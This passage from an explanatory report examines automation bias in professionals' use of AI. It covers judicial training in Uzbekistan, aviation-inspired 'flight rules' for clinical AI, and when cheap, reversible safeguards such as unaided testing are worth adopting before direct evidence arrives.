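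Other countries are planning on similar assumptions. The Russian-language article *Превентивная психологическая подготовка судей к внедрению систем искусственного интеллекта* (Gulyamov, 2026) proposes three stages of training to prepare judges in Uzbekistan for AI. They would learn about automation bias, practise evaluating AI recommendations and then form lasting habits. The proposal draws on Uzbek legislation, international research and psychological theory, not on tests of how Uzbek judges use software. Practice in evaluating recommendations could help any judge, but lessons that only warn against deferring to AI might make a sceptical judge worse at using it.

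General policy advice draws on even more distant evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) bases its recommendations for organisations that use AI on case studies of Tesla cars, Airbus and Boeing aircraft, and two American missile-defence systems. Most of its advice is broad enough to apply in other fields, for example that users should understand what a system can do. In the missile-defence case, the US Army and Navy managed comparable weapons very differently, with the Army leaning towards trusting the system and the Navy towards trusting the human operator, which is a good argument for testing locally.

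### "Flight rules" for clinical AI

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), is the most explicit recent attempt to apply lessons from aviation to medicine. The group, which includes eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, makes five proposals and wants doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot.

| Proposal | Support from medicine | Precedent in aviation |
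|---|---|---|
| Test clinicians without AI and require some unaided practice | Doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after using AI routinely. Britain's diabetic eye screening already tests its graders | Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on easy flights |
| Teach basic skills before giving trainees AI | Mostly concern about future doctors, plus research on how people learn with AI | Some younger pilots came to depend on autopilot |
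| Define a minimum of AI literacy | Reviews of what doctors should know | None given |
| Rehearse AI failures in simulations | Some eye surgeons practise for rare complications | Pilots must spend set hours in simulators |
| Know when to override AI or switch it off | Anaesthetists must know when to take over from automated systems | Pilots reduce automation when they no longer understand it |

Unaided testing has the best medical support, though the colonoscopy study was only a before-and-after comparison. Ong and colleagues also suggest that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with AI, as a sign of over-reliance. Agreement alone can't show over-reliance, but the unaided cases would provide a comparison.

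If the AI is useful, practising without it on real cases means worse results. Based on the MASAI trial's figures, a service that screened 100,000 women and read 5 percent of their mammograms without AI would find about seven fewer cancers at screening. It could avoid this by testing radiologists on old mammograms with known outcomes.

Simulation training relies more on analogy, though it has some experimental support. The life-support experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail makes people check it more, but the participants were not doctors. Ong and colleagues also mention surprise breaks, in which the AI becomes unavailable without notice. A break would show whether a doctor can still work alone, but a hospital would have to show her wrong advice to test whether she notices it.

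The analogy is weakest for the rule about switching AI off. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot can see at once how the aircraft responds. Pilots also may not use automatic landing systems beyond published limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that language models, which can produce confident errors, have no such limits, and that nobody yet knows whether engineers can build them in. A doctor who receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis from a language model may have no sign that they should take over.

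Aviation is better used here as a source of ideas to test than as evidence that those ideas will work. Ong and colleagues similarly describe the parallels as transferable principles rather than a blueprint.

### When precaution is reasonable

Defenders of rules borrowed from aviation and shipping can reply that waiting for direct evidence is also risky. If over-reliance grows as tools improve, a court that acts only once its judges defer too much to a tool may find the habit hard to break. Some of the monitoring experiments support this worry, and staff hired after Allegheny County introduced its child-welfare tool may handle faulty scores less well than their predecessors did.

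Restricting a tool is not always the cautious choice, however. Medicare would have saved a great deal of money by waiting for better evidence on CAD, but a Swedish region that refused AI-supported screening today would probably find fewer cancers. Safeguards also differ in how much time they take and how much harm they risk. A hospital could ask a random sample of its doctors to record an answer before they see the software's advice. That would take little time, the hospital could stop at any time, and the results would show whether the doctors follow too much bad advice or reject too much good advice. A compulsory pause takes time in every case and may harm averse users from the first day.

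It therefore makes sense to adopt cheap, reversible safeguards early, even if the only support for them is an analogy with aviation or shipping, and to ask for evidence from the profession itself before imposing costly ones. Safeguards will also need new tests as tools improve, because one that suits an error-prone tool may do more harm than good when errors become rare.

### The opposite mistake

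Surveys in which professionals say they distrust automation can lead to the reverse error of believing that experts are safe from automation bias. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but wrong advice misled them about as much whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human.

CAD may have had a similar effect. Radiologists had to dismiss almost all of its marks, so they had good reason to have a low opinion of it. Yet Lehman and colleagues cite a large laboratory study by Taplin and co-authors in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible, uncalcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. Some of the unmarked lesions may have looked less suspicious to both the radiologists and the software. But someone who expects software to mark far too much could also find it especially reassuring when it marks nothing.

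A hospital that skipped safeguards because its staff said they distrusted AI would risk staff following the tool when it was wrong. In the invented example, even the averse users did so in 60 of the 300 cases where the tool was wrong.
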